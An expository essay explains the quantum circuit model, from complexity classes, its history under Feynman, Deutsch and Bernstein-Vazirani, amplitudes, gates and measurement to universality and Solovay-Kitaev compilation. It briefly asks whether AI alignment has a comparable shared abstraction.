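# The Quantum Circuit Model as a Shared Abstraction, and Whether AI Alignment Has an Equivalent

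## Complexity classes and the first models of a quantum computer

A quantum computer calculates with physical parts, such as single atoms or particles of light, whose behaviour only quantum mechanics describes correctly. The quantum circuit model, the standard mathematical description of such a machine, consists of a row of two-state units, a list of elementary operations to carry out on them in order, and a measurement at the end. The model is the same whether the units are atoms or something else, so a computer scientist with no training in physics can learn it and prove theorems about what a quantum computer can and cannot do.

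Stephen Fenner's *A Physics-Free Introduction to the Quantum Computation Model* (2003) was written for this reader. Fenner, a computer scientist, assigned the question of whether people can build a reliable large-scale quantum computer to physics and engineering. He placed the question of what they could do with one nearer to algorithms and complexity theory. He complained that the subject daunted the people best equipped to work on it, because introductions so often explained the qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) through physics. He also admitted that the line between the disciplines is untidy. The simple model that let a newcomer in 2003 ignore the physics exists because physicists and computer scientists had worked on it together for years.

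### What an abstraction hides

An abstraction is a description that keeps the features needed for a class of questions and hides the rest. For example, an ordinary computer chip contains billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, but the programmer works with bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Most programmers never need to know how a bit is stored. Matuschak and Nielsen point out in *Quantum computing for the very curious* that a memory chip typically stores it as a charge on a tiny capacitor, while an old-fashioned hard disk stores it in a tiny magnet.

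Electrons obey quantum mechanics, which makes the behaviour of any single electron partly random. According to *The Birth of Quantum Computing*, engineers therefore use many electrons for each 0 or 1 to keep this randomness from affecting the result.

An abstraction leaks when a detail it hides changes the answer to a question. Where the bits are stored affects how fast a program sorts a list, but not whether it sorts the list correctly. Memory on the processor responds far faster than a disk, so people who write high-performance code take storage into account. In the 1970s, some scientists feared a more serious leak. As chip features shrank, they worried that electrons would "tunnel" through the thinning walls between conductors and cause errors, which would have made even correct programs give wrong answers. Because the same abstraction can be sound for one question and leak for another,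 it makes little sense to call it good without naming the question.

### Circuits and the problems they solve

Complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. Its simplest machine is the Boolean circuit, a sequence of logical operations (gates) on bits. One of Fenner's examples has three bits, a, b and c, and three gates. The first gate replaces b with "a AND b", the second flips a, and the third replaces the middle bit with "middle bit OR c". If the bits start as 1, 0, 1, they stay the same after the first gate, become 0, 0, 1 after the second, and end as 0, 1, 1. For any starting values a, b and c, the middle bit ends as "(a AND b) OR c", and one can take it as the output.

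A single circuit handles inputs of only one length. A general method therefore consists of a family of circuits, one for each length, and an ordinary program that quickly prints the right circuit. Scott Aaronson explains in *PHYS771 Lecture 10* that without this program, someone could wire into each circuit the answer to a question that no algorithm can settle, such as whether a given program ever halts.

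An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, or 10,000 for numbers of 100 digits. Trying every string of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰. In the field's standard textbook, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, Nielsen and Chuang treat "efficient" as roughly equivalent to "polynomial time". The convention is crude, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would also count as efficient, but small changes to the machine do not change which algorithms qualify.

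A complexity class is a set of problems solvable within a stated limit on some resource. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary deterministic computer can solve in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on given inputs is in P, because the computer can find the output in one pass through the gates.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether any input makes a given Boolean circuit output 1. An input that does so is the proof, and a computer can check it quickly by evaluating the circuit. Finding such an input may be hard, because n input bits allow 2ⁿ combinations and no known polynomial-time method works for every circuit.

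BPP is the class of problems that a computer with random bits solves in polynomial time with error at most 1/3. One example is checking whether two complicated algebraic formulas are the same polynomial. Expanding them could produce exponentially many terms, but substituting random numbers and comparing the results is much quicker. Identical polynomials always agree, and different ones almost always disagree if the numbers come from a large enough range. Nielsen and Chuang's historical example is the randomised test for prime numbers that Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen devised in the 1970s, though Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test in 2002. The 1/3 threshold has no special importance, because running the algorithm 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the error to below 1 in 100.

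Fenner defines all three classes using families of polynomial-size circuits in which some gates flip coins. The classes differ only in the required probability that the circuit outputs 1.

| Class | Chance of output 1 if the answer is no | Chance of output 1 if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| NP | 0 | more than 0 |
| BPP | at most 1/3 | at least 2/3 |

For NP, the coin flips pick a candidate solution at random and the remaining gates check it. The chance of picking a correct one may be only 1 in 10³⁰, so the row serves as a definition and nobody could use such a circuit in practice. Repetition works for BPP because of the gap in its row.

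PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is a game in which two players take turns fixing the input bits of a circuit, the first trying to make the output 1 and the second trying to make it 0. The problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win. In the three-gate circuit above, a player who sets a and later c can do so by choosing c = 1. For a large circuit, a computer can check every line of play one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. The search takes exponential time but very little memory. PSPACE contains P, NP and BPP, since a machine can try every guess or every run of coin flips in turn. Nobody has proved that it contains anything outside P.

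An interactive proof is a conversation in which a weak checker questions a strong prover it does not trust. The checker has random bits and polynomial time, while the prover has unlimited computing power. If the claim is true, an honest prover must convince the checker with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover may succeed with probability above 1/3. For example, a colour-blind checker holds two otherwise identical balls that a friend claims are red and green. The checker hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. If the colours differ, the friend is right every time. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, that the problems with interactive proofs are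 exactly those in PSPACE. A checker can therefore verify who wins certain games that have too many lines of play for it to search.

### From a physics question to a list of gates

None of these definitions involves quantum mechanics. The link came from the physicist Richard Feynman's complaint about simulation. Edward Fredkin of MIT asked Feynman to give the keynote at a conference on physics and computation near Boston in May 1981. *The Birth of Quantum Computing* reports that Feynman at first refused to speak about the two subjects together, arguing that physics is about probability and computing is about reliability, but then changed his mind.

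In his published talk *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) started from the accepted view among computer scientists that once a computer is universal, "it doesn't matter how it's manufactured". He then required that the number of computer parts needed to simulate a piece of nature grow in proportion to its volume in space and time. Quantum mechanics seemed to break this rule because a full description assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of the particles. Fifty points with two possible states each require 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵, and a hundred points require about 10³⁰. Feynman proposed building the computer itself from quantum parts, using a lattice in which each point is either occupied or empty.

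Feynman used that lattice to represent many different fields and particles in the same way, as patterns of two-state points. He was unsure whether it could imitate every kind of particle, and he left open the question of which quantum systems can simulate which others.

He also asked whether an ordinary computer with random bits could imitate a quantum system without storing the amplitudes. When he rewrote the quantum equations to look like equations for probabilities, some of the "probabilities" came out negative. His example was a pair of photons that fly apart to two detectors set 30 degrees from each other. If each photon carries its own instructions, the detectors can agree at most two-thirds of the time, but quantum mechanics predicts three-quarters, and experiments confirm it. This is a strong result about locality but weaker evidence about computing speed, because a single classical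 computer that holds the data for both photons can easily reproduce the three-quarters. The case for a speed advantage rested on the number of amplitudes a classical computer would have to store.

Feynman's lattice was not yet a programmable machine. David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, objected that one "programs" it by giving it new laws of motion, and that Feynman had not modelled a mechanism for doing so. Deutsch required the laws to be fixed and the program to be part of the starting state. His machine has a finite processor and an unlimited memory tape, like the abstract computer Alan Turing described in 1936, but its processor and tape are made of two-state quantum units. It runs in steps of equal duration and applies the same mathematical operation at each step.

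This construction leaves out much of the physics. Time becomes a count of steps, and Deutsch did not need to specify the state between them. He labelled the two states of each unit 0 and 1, where physicists customarily write −1/2 and +1/2. A single matrix represents the particular forces at work in a device. But his purpose was still physical. He wanted a universal machine that could perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and he was less concerned with how the resources a computation needs grow with the size of its input. His findings on speed were modest. He proved that the form of quantum parallelism he studied could not reduce the average running time of the tasks he considered.

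In 1989 Deutsch replaced the tape machine with networks of gates. Two-state units travel along "wires" from one gate to the next. *Universality in Quantum Computation* (1995) describes them as carried "inertly", meaning they change only at the gates. The model therefore leaves out the physics of storage and transport.

In 1993, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani brought the model into complexity theory by asking which problems a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most 1/3. This class of problems is now called BQP. Aaronson finds it astounding that nobody seriously asked this until the 1990s, even though the tools had all been available since the 1960s. An amplitude can have infinitely many decimal places, and a machine that relied on all of them would be an unrealistic analogue device. In the full version of their paper (1997), Bernstein and Vazirani proved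 that a computation of T steps needs amplitudes only to a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of T.

Their theorem that BQP lies inside PSPACE sharpened Feynman's complaint that an ordinary computer could not hold all the amplitudes, by showing that it does not need to. As Aaronson explains, the amplitude of a final outcome is a sum over all the paths by which the computation could reach it, an idea Feynman had used in the 1940s. A classical machine can compute the contribution of one path, add it to a running total, and reuse the memory for the next path. There are exponentially many paths, so the known obstacle is time. The theorem also explains why the advantage of quantum computers is still unproved. Proving that BQP contains a problem outside BPP would also prove that PSPACE is larger than P.

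This theory kept an awkward feature of Deutsch's machine. The position of the tape is itself a quantum quantity, so in a single step the tape can move forwards, backwards or, in the quantum sense, both. Andrew Yao proved in 1993 that circuits can do without the moving tape. *Feynman’s computer*, a short account of the history, reports his result that a quantum circuit can compute whatever a quantum Turing machine computes efficiently, and conversely. Theorists could now fix in advance which qubits each gate acts on and describe a computation as a list of gates.

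### The question for AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend. It is difficult partly because people can rarely write down everything they want, and partly because a system may behave well when someone checks it and badly elsewhere.

Quantum mechanics was a settled theory by 1981, so Feynman and Deutsch could choose what to leave out of a description that already worked. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory that predicts how a trained neural network will behave in a new situation, and no agreed mathematical form for "what people intend." Some part of the problem may still have a usable abstraction. A mathematician or computer scientist who has never trained a neural network would have to be able to learn it, solve a problem stated in it, and give people who train neural networks a result they can use. A candidate may fail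 because its theorems have no bearing on real systems, or because working on it requires an insider's knowledge.

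## States, gates and measurement

To follow a quantum computation written as a list of gates, a newcomer needs to know what the gates act on, which gates are allowed and how to read the result. Fenner, and the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *One Complexity Theorist's View of Quantum Computing*, both explain this by making two changes to ordinary probability.

### From probabilities to amplitudes

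When a program makes random choices, someone who has not looked at one of its bits can describe the bit by two numbers, the probability that it is 0 and the probability that it is 1. For example, the pair (3/4, 1/4) describes a bit that is three times as likely to be 0 as 1. The numbers are never negative, and they sum to 1.

An operation on the bit is a matrix, a square table of numbers with one column for each value the bit might have. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, describes an operation that leaves a 0 alone and replaces a 1 with a fair coin flip. Its columns are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). If the bit starts as (3/4, 1/4), its probability of being 0 afterwards is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 7/8, and its probability of being 1 is 1/8. Mathematicians call a matrix stochastic if it has no negative entries and each column sums to 1. Such a matrix always turns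 probabilities into probabilities.

A longer computation applies one stochastic matrix after another. As Fortnow observes, the probability of an outcome is then a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of the probabilities of its steps. The proof that BQP is contained in PSPACE uses a similar sum.

The quantum model keeps the lists of numbers, the matrices and the sum over paths. Fenner changes only the conditions on the matrices. Their entries may be negative, and each matrix must preserve the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list instead of the sum of the numbers. These numbers are called amplitudes, and their squares are the probabilities. For example, a qubit with amplitudes 3/5 and −4/5 gives 0 with probability 9/25 and 1 with probability 16/25.

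Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 9*, explains why the rule uses squares. For any power other than 1 or 2, the only matrices that preserve the sum are those that shuffle the outcomes or change signs, so the theory would have nothing like a coin flip. He concludes that mathematicians could have invented quantum mechanics in the 19th century without any experiments. Ray Laflamme, a physicist in his audience, replied that none of them did until there were experiments that required it. Ordinary probability, which uses the power 1, is also consistent, so only experiments could show that nature uses squares.

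Physicists let amplitudes be complex numbers, which have an ordinary part and a multiple of √−1. The probability is then the square of the amplitude's size. One reason Aaronson gives for using complex numbers is that if an operation takes one second, it should be possible to carry out half of it in half a second. Changing the sign of one of a qubit's two amplitudes is a mirror reflection, and no 2×2 matrix of real numbers performs half a reflection. The choice matters little for computing, since any circuit with complex amplitudes can be converted into one with real amplitudes by adding one qubit, as Fenner shows. Real numbers are therefore enough for the examples below.

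### Two coin flips and two Hadamard gates

A fair coin flip turns any bit into (1/2, 1/2). A second flip leaves it at (1/2, 1/2), and the starting value cannot be recovered.

The nearest quantum counterpart is the Hadamard gate. It turns a 0 into (1/√2, 1/√2) and a 1 into (1/√2, −1/√2). Anyone who measures the qubit straight afterwards sees 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, just as with a coin. The difference appears when a second Hadamard gate follows without a measurement in between. Starting from 0, the computation can take four paths:

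| Path | Probability with two coin flips | Amplitude with two Hadamard gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 |

With coins, each final value has probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. With Hadamard gates, the amplitude of 0 is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the amplitude of 1 is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the qubit always returns to 0. Similarly, a qubit that starts as 1 returns to 1. This adding and cancelling of the paths' amplitudes is called interference. Aaronson regards the cancellation as the source of everything strange about quantum mechanics, since probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel.

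A qubit with two non-zero amplitudes is in a superposition, which is different from being in one of two states with some probability. David Mermin's *From Cbits to Qbits* (2002) uses the same calculation to show the difference. If the first Hadamard gate left the qubit as either 0 or 1, with nobody knowing which, the second gate would act on a definite state and a measurement would give a random result. Instead, the measurement gives 0 every time.

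Signs can therefore carry information that an immediate measurement would not reveal. Fenner inserts a gate between the two Hadamards that reverses only the sign of the amplitude of 1. The state before the second Hadamard is now (1/√2, −1/√2) instead of (1/√2, 1/√2). A measurement at that point would still give 0 or 1 with equal probability, but after the second Hadamard the qubit is certain to be 1. Reversing the sign of every amplitude at once, however, never affects any result.

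### Making an entangled pair

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the left qubit has amplitudes (a, b) and the right qubit has (c, d), the pair's amplitudes are the products ac, ad, bc and bd.

The controlled-NOT gate flips the right qubit if the left one is 1 and otherwise does nothing. In terms of amplitudes, it swaps those of 10 and 11. One Hadamard gate and one controlled-NOT produce a state that no such products can describe:

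| Step | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with both qubits at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadamard on the left qubit | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| Controlled-NOT | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 |

Measuring both qubits now gives 00 or 11, each with probability 1/2. Mermin gives a quick test for whether each qubit has a state of its own. If the first has amplitudes a and b for 0 and 1, and the second has c and d, then the product of the pair's amplitudes for 00 and 11 equals the product for 01 and 10, because ac × bd = ad × bc. Here the first product is 1/2 and the second is 0, so the pair has a definite state but neither qubit does. Physicists call such qubits entangled.

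Two sealed envelopes that contain the same random bit match every time, so matching results alone are not remarkable. But suppose someone applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit before measuring. If the qubits had already been both 0 or both 1, each would now give an independent random bit, and they would match half the time. For the entangled pair, the two Hadamards leave all four amplitudes unchanged, so the results still match every time.

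### What a measurement returns

A state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. A full description of n random classical bits also needs 2ⁿ numbers, as Aaronson (2007) pointed out in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 9*. The exponential growth that Feynman complained about is therefore not unique to quantum states, although people often treat it as the secret of quantum computing. The classical numbers can always be interpreted as ignorance about which single path the bits followed. Interference rules out that interpretation for amplitudes, because paths the computation "did not take" can cancel the one it did.

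A measurement of all n qubits returns one string of n bits. The probability of each string is the squared magnitude of its amplitude (the Born rule). The measurement leaves the qubits in the state for the string it returned, so a second measurement gives the same string. Repeated measurements of the same qubits therefore cannot reveal the original amplitudes. Holevo's theorem, which *From Information Theory Puzzles in Deletion Channels to Deniability in Quantum Cryptography* (2020) summarises, limits the classical information obtainable from n qubits to n bits.

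A program can also measure only some of the qubits. Suppose two qubits have amplitude 1/√3 for each of 00, 01 and 10, and amplitude 0 for 11. Measuring the left qubit gives 0 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. In that case, only the amplitudes for 00 and 01 remain, rescaled so that their squares sum to 1, and the right qubit has amplitudes (1/√2, 1/√2). Measuring the left qubit gives 1 with probability 1/3, and the right qubit is then certain to be 0.

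These rules make it hard to get anything useful out of the 2ⁿ amplitudes. Mermin describes the general strategy as choosing gates that make most of the amplitudes zero or close to it, so that any string likely to be measured carries useful information. An occasional wrong result does no harm if the answer is easy to check, as with the factors of a large number.

### Reversible gates and postponed measurements

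A matrix that preserves the sum of squares always has an inverse that does the same, so for every gate there is a gate that undoes it. Fortnow advises readers to think of this reversibility as a consequence of the rules, not an extra requirement.

Reversibility rules out some familiar gates. The gate that replaces b with "a AND b" turns both 00 and 01 into 00, so no later gate can recover the input. The usual substitute is the Toffoli gate, which acts on three bits and flips the third if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as "a AND b", and a and b stay unchanged. Fenner notes that reversible gates can do everything ordinary gates do with only a constant factor more gates, so a quantum circuit can carry out any classical computation with little overhead.

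Measurement is the only irreversible step. A circuit can include a measurement partway through and use the result to choose later gates, but theorists usually assume that all measurements come at the end. *Lecture Notes on Quantum Algorithms for Scientific Computation* (2022) explains that an earlier measurement can be replaced by recording the value in an extra qubit. The extra qubit is needed because deleting the measurement can change the result. If a qubit that starts at 0 is measured between two Hadamard gates, the second gate acts on a definite 0 or 1 and the final result is random. Without the measurement or the extra qubit, the two gates cancel and the result is always 0.

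A controlled-NOT can make the record. After the first Hadamard and the controlled-NOT, the two qubits are the entangled pair above, with amplitudes (1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2). The second Hadamard on the left qubit changes these to (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, −1/2). The left qubit is 0 in the outcomes 00 and 01, so its probability of giving 0 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, the same as if someone had measured it midway. The two paths that used to cancel now leave different values in the extra qubit, so they end in different outcomes and their amplitudes can no longer cancel. If the original circuit applied some gate only when the measured bit was 1, the new circuit uses a controlled version of that gate.

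The same effect can spoil a computation by accident. If a circuit doesn't clear its working bits, they may record which path the computation took and so prevent interference. Fortnow describes a remedy by Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani: compute the answer, copy it to a fresh qubit, and run the computation backwards to clear everything else.

Each postponed measurement can require an extra qubit. According to *Eliminating Intermediate Measurements using Pseudorandom Generators* (2021), the standard method turns an algorithm that uses S qubits and T steps into one that may need S + T qubits. An algorithm with fifty qubits and a million steps could then need about a million qubits. The extra qubits make no difference to BQP, because a polynomial number of steps adds only a polynomial number of qubits. They do matter for questions about memory, where theorists needed cleverer constructions.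 *Quantum Logspace Algorithm for Powering Matrices with Bounded Norm* (2020) includes a proof that intermediate measurements are unnecessary even when the number of qubits grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

### What a physics course teaches and the model omits

These rules take a few hours to learn, far less time than a physics degree spends on quantum mechanics. *Quantum mechanics curriculum in the US* (Buzzell, Barthelemy and Atherton, 2024) examined courses at US research universities and found a mean of 63.5 classroom hours on quantum topics at the 56 institutions with complete records. The most common themes were the Schrödinger equation, which governs how a quantum state changes over time, and quantum mechanics in three dimensions, which includes the hydrogen atom. Nearly three-quarters of instructors began with the position of a particle in space, which requires differential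 equations, rather than a two-state system, which requires only matrices.

The circuit model leaves out position. It describes a state with a finite list of amplitudes, whereas a particle's wave function assigns an amplitude to each of the infinitely many points in space. The model also leaves out the particle itself. A qubit may be the polarisation of a photon or the spin of an electron, but the model doesn't include the particle's mass or charge.

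The circuit model also omits the Hamiltonian, the mathematical object that describes a system's energy and determines how its state changes over time. Engineers need it to work out, for example, how long to shine a laser at an atom to produce a Hadamard gate, but an algorithm designer needs only the resulting matrix. Planck's constant relates the energies in the Hamiltonian to the duration of the laser pulse, so engineers need it to choose that duration, but it does not appear in the finished matrix. Mermin reports that a specialist in quantum optics once asked indignantly where the constant had gone. Mermin thought the complaint confused computer science with computer engineering.

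### Mermin's case for teaching only this much

In December 2001, Mermin told the director of the Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara that he taught computer scientists the quantum mechanics they needed in four or five lectures. The director replied that an application that could be taught after a four-hour introduction could not have serious intellectual content, because physicists take years to develop a feeling for the subject.

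Mermin answered that most of those years are spent learning things the computer scientist does not need. Much of the mathematical difficulty comes from continuous space and time, while a quantum computer consists of a finite number of two-state units that change in separate steps. The hardest skill is judging which features of a real laboratory system an abstract description must include, but the theory of quantum computing starts with that description already finished. Like Fenner, Mermin left building the machine to people with a physicist's experience. He concluded that his version was limited in scope but "neither oversimplified nor incomplete" for its purpose.

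We can test this claim by asking which facts of quantum mechanics a student could derive from the circuit rules alone. A simplified picture of the atom as a miniature solar system would fail such a test, because it gives wrong answers that teachers have to correct in a later course.

One such fact is that nobody can build a machine that copies an unknown quantum state. A copying gate would have to turn a 0 and a blank qubit into 00, and a 1 and a blank into 11. Because gates are matrices, it would then have to turn (1/√2, 1/√2) and a blank into the entangled pair (1/√2, 0, 0, 1/√2). Two real copies would instead have amplitudes (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The student also gets a version of the uncertainty principle. A qubit that is certain to give 0 when measured directly gives a random result if it goes through a Hadamard gate first, and one that is certain to give 0 after the Hadamard gives a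 random result when measured directly.

The rules even yield results of the kind that Feynman illustrated with his pair of photons. Mermin (2003), in *Lecture Notes on Quantum Computation*, takes the state with amplitude 1/√3 for each of 00, 01 and 10 and gives the left qubit to Alice and the right one to Bob, far away. Each may apply a Hadamard gate before measuring. A few lines of arithmetic give the following:

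- If neither applies the gate, they never both get 1.
- If only one of them applies the gate and gets 1, the other always gets 1 too.
- If both apply it, they both get 1 with probability 1/12.

Suppose Alice and Bob both apply the gate and get 1, and that neither person's choice can affect the other's result. If Alice had left her gate out, Bob would still have got 1, so she would have got 1 as well. By the same argument, Bob would have got 1 without his gate. Then both would have got 1 with no gates, which never happens. So it cannot be true that each result was fixed in advance and independent of the other person's choice.

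The advantage can also be measured in the CHSH game, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Alice and Bob each receive a random bit and, without communicating, each answer with a bit. They win if their answers match, except when both received 1, in which case the answers must differ. Players without entanglement win at most 75% of the time, which they can achieve by always answering 0. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) show how players who share an entangled pair can win about 85% of the time, and report Boris Tsirelson's proof that no amount of entanglement does better.

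None of this lets Alice send Bob a message. With Mermin's state, Bob gets 1 with probability 1/3 when he measures directly, whether or not Alice has applied her gate. Mermin proves from the same rules that, for any state, no gate Alice applies changes Bob's probabilities. Physicists still disagree about what the 1/12 means. Some see it as an influence at a distance, while Mermin thinks it makes no sense to ask what Bob "would have got". Both sides calculate the same number, so a computer scientist does not have to choose between them.

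The model passes this test because its rules are an exact part of quantum mechanics, restricted to finite systems and separate steps. It cannot predict anything that depends on the physics it omits, such as the colours of light that hydrogen emits or how long a gate takes. It also cannot show that any real object behaves like a qubit. In *Quantum Interference*, Artur Ekert warns against concluding that the foundations of computing are purely abstract, because computation is a physical process. Mermin agrees that one cannot separate the theory of computation from the physical means of carrying it out. He claims only that a user of the theory can take the physicists' rules as given.

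Mermin allowed for two exceptions. Adiabatic quantum computing, which changes a system's state gradually instead of applying separate gates, requires a broader knowledge of quantum theory. Error correction, which protects a computation from noise, requires assuming that the same rules govern everything the qubits might interact with, including the surrounding air. Mermin suggested that computer scientists who found this too much to accept could treat the surroundings as a large collection of extra qubits that accidental gates connect to the useful ones.

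## Why the choice of gates and hardware does not change the theory

Trapped-ion and photonic quantum computers have different gates available, and both may lack an exact Hadamard gate. Theorists have proved that these differences do not change BQP, the class of problems a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with error at most 1/3. If they did, a theorem about quantum circuits would apply to only one kind of device.

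### What counts as a BQP algorithm

Watrous (2008), in *Quantum Computational Complexity*, places a problem in BQP if there is a family of quantum circuits for it with these properties:

- There is one circuit for each input length, and a classical computer can write out the circuit for length n in time polynomial in n.
- Every gate comes from a fixed finite list.
- The circuit starts with the n input bits and as many extra qubits as it needs, each in the state 0.
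- Measuring one chosen qubit at the end gives 1 with probability at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and at most 1/3 if the answer is no.

A computer that runs for polynomial time can write down only polynomially many gates, so the circuits have at most polynomial size. The definition also covers problems with a promise, such as that some quantity is either above 0.6 or below 0.4. The algorithm may give any answer on inputs that don't satisfy the promise.

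As with Boolean circuits, requiring that a classical computer can write out the circuit stops a designer from hiding uncomputable answers in the wiring. Dropping this requirement gives a larger class, which *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms* calls BQP/poly. BQP stays the same if a quantum computer writes out the circuit instead, because one larger quantum circuit can first work out the circuit's description and then run that circuit. Aaronson sets the proof as an exercise for his students.

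### Which gates are enough

For any yes-or-no function, some reversible matrix computes the answer in a single step. If theorists counted that matrix as one gate, every problem would be easy. They therefore allow only gates that act on a few qubits, usually one to three, and ask which of these can build everything else.

Adriano Barenco and colleagues proved in 1995 that the controlled-NOT gate and all the one-qubit gates together can build any operation on any number of qubits exactly. But there are infinitely many one-qubit gates, and no finite list can reproduce them all exactly. A finite list is called universal if circuits made from it can approximate any operation to any desired accuracy. Yaoyun Shi showed in 2002 that the Toffoli and Hadamard gates are enough, provided one uses the extra qubit described earlier to handle complex amplitudes. According to Aaronson, almost any single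 two-qubit gate is universal on its own.

The choice of gates does matter in some cases. The Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates produced an entangled pair in two steps, but the Gottesman-Knill theorem shows that a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these two gates, so entanglement alone does not give a quantum computer its advantage.

Fenner reports Shi's result that the controlled-NOT becomes universal together with any one-qubit gate that, applied twice, turns a 0 or a 1 into a superposition. The Hadamard gate does not meet this condition because applying it twice does nothing. A gate that turns 0 into (3/5, 4/5) and 1 into (−4/5, 3/5) meets it, since applying it twice turns 0 into (−7/25, 24/25). Every entry in the matrices of this gate and the controlled-NOT is 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 or ±1. Fortnow credits Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang, and independently Solovay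 and Yao, with proving that these seven numbers are enough for all of BQP.

*Succinct Infinite-Horizon Lyapunov and LQR Value Problems Are BQP-Complete* (Serry and Liu, 2026) uses even simpler numbers, only 0, ±1/2 and ±1. The entries of a Hadamard gate are ±1/√2, but whenever the circuit applies one, it applies another at the same time to a spare qubit. The matrix for the two together has entries ±1/√2 × 1/√2 = ±1/2. The circuit never acts on the spare qubit again, so the result stays the same.

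### How errors add up

A circuit built from approximate gates gives approximate answers, and one might fear that small errors grow as they pass through later gates. If every step doubled the error, it would be a billion times larger after thirty steps. Quantum gates cannot do this, because a matrix that preserves the sum of the squares of the amplitudes also preserves the distance between any two states. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their amplitudes.)

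Suppose a circuit has T gates, and each substitute gate produces a state within distance δ of the original gate's output for any input. If we replace the gates one at a time, starting with the first, each replacement moves the state at that point in the circuit by at most δ. The remaining gates are the same before and after the replacement, so they do not enlarge the difference. After T replacements, the final state has moved by at most Tδ.

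If two states are at distance d, the probabilities they give for any measurement result differ by at most 2d, so the probability of getting 1 changes by at most 2Tδ. In a circuit of a million gates, making each gate accurate to 5 parts in a billion keeps this change to at most 1/100. Ten times as many gates need only one more decimal digit of accuracy.

No laboratory gate is accurate to 5 parts in a billion, and a device with a fixed error per gate will fail on a long enough circuit. Engineers need error correction to run longer circuits. Theorists instead use the bound to translate one ideal list of gates into another.

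### What it costs to approximate a gate

Robert Solovay and Alexei Kitaev proved in the 1990s that, for any universal list of gates, the length of the sequence needed for accuracy ε grows only as a fixed power of log(1/ε), which is roughly the number of correct digits. The translation would be useless if each extra digit instead made the sequence ten times longer. A classical computer can also find the sequence quickly.

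The standard algorithm improves a rough approximation in rounds. Suppose it can already approximate every one-qubit gate to within a small error ε. For a particular gate, it computes the small correction still needed and writes it as four rotations: V, then W, then V undone, then W undone. These would cancel completely if the order of V and W made no difference. Because V and W are small, the rotations nearly cancel, and so do most of the errors in approximating them, leaving a new error of about ε¹·⁵.

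The new sequence is five times as long, because it contains the old approximation and one sequence for each of the four rotations. Each round multiplies the number of correct digits by 1.5 and the length by 5, so the length grows as the number of digits to the power log 5 / log 1.5, or about 3.97.

The method assumes that the device can undo its own gates exactly, which may not be true of unusual or noisy hardware. Bouland and Giurgică-Tiron removed this assumption in *Efficient Universal Quantum Compilation* (2021). However, for one qubit, each round of their method multiplies the length by 33 instead of 5, which raises the power to about 8.62. Bouland, Shyaka and Zhang lowered the power to 2.988 in *Breaking the cubic barrier for the inverse-free Solovay-Kitaev algorithm* (2026), which also reviews the improvements to date. They developed their new general method through many rounds of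 interaction with the language models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Algorithm | Can it undo gates? | Power | Growth in length when the number of digits doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 3.97 | 16 times |
| Kitaev, Shen and Vyalyi (2002) | Yes | 3 | 8 times |
| Kuperberg (2023) | Yes | 1.440 | 2.7 times |
| Yehuda (2026), one qubit | Yes | 1.138 | 2.2 times |
| Bouland and Giurgică-Tiron (2021), one qubit | No | 8.62 | about 390 times |
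| Bouland and colleagues (2026), one qubit | No | 2.988 | 7.9 times |

The power cannot fall below 1, because there are too few short sequences to approximate every gate. For some sets of gates that matter in error correction, existing algorithms achieve a power of 1.

BQP is the same whichever row an engineer uses. Each gate in a circuit of T gates needs to be accurate to a number of digits proportional to log T, so even with the standard algorithm the translated circuit has about T × (log T)⁴ gates. This is polynomial in the input length if T is. But the theorem applies only to gates on a fixed number of qubits. Watrous points out that some operations on n qubits need exponentially many gates.

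### Why the entries must be computable

Allowing any real number as an entry in a gate is a problem because its digits can contain answers that no computer could work out. A circuit of T gates is affected only by roughly the first log T digits, but even those can contain such answers.

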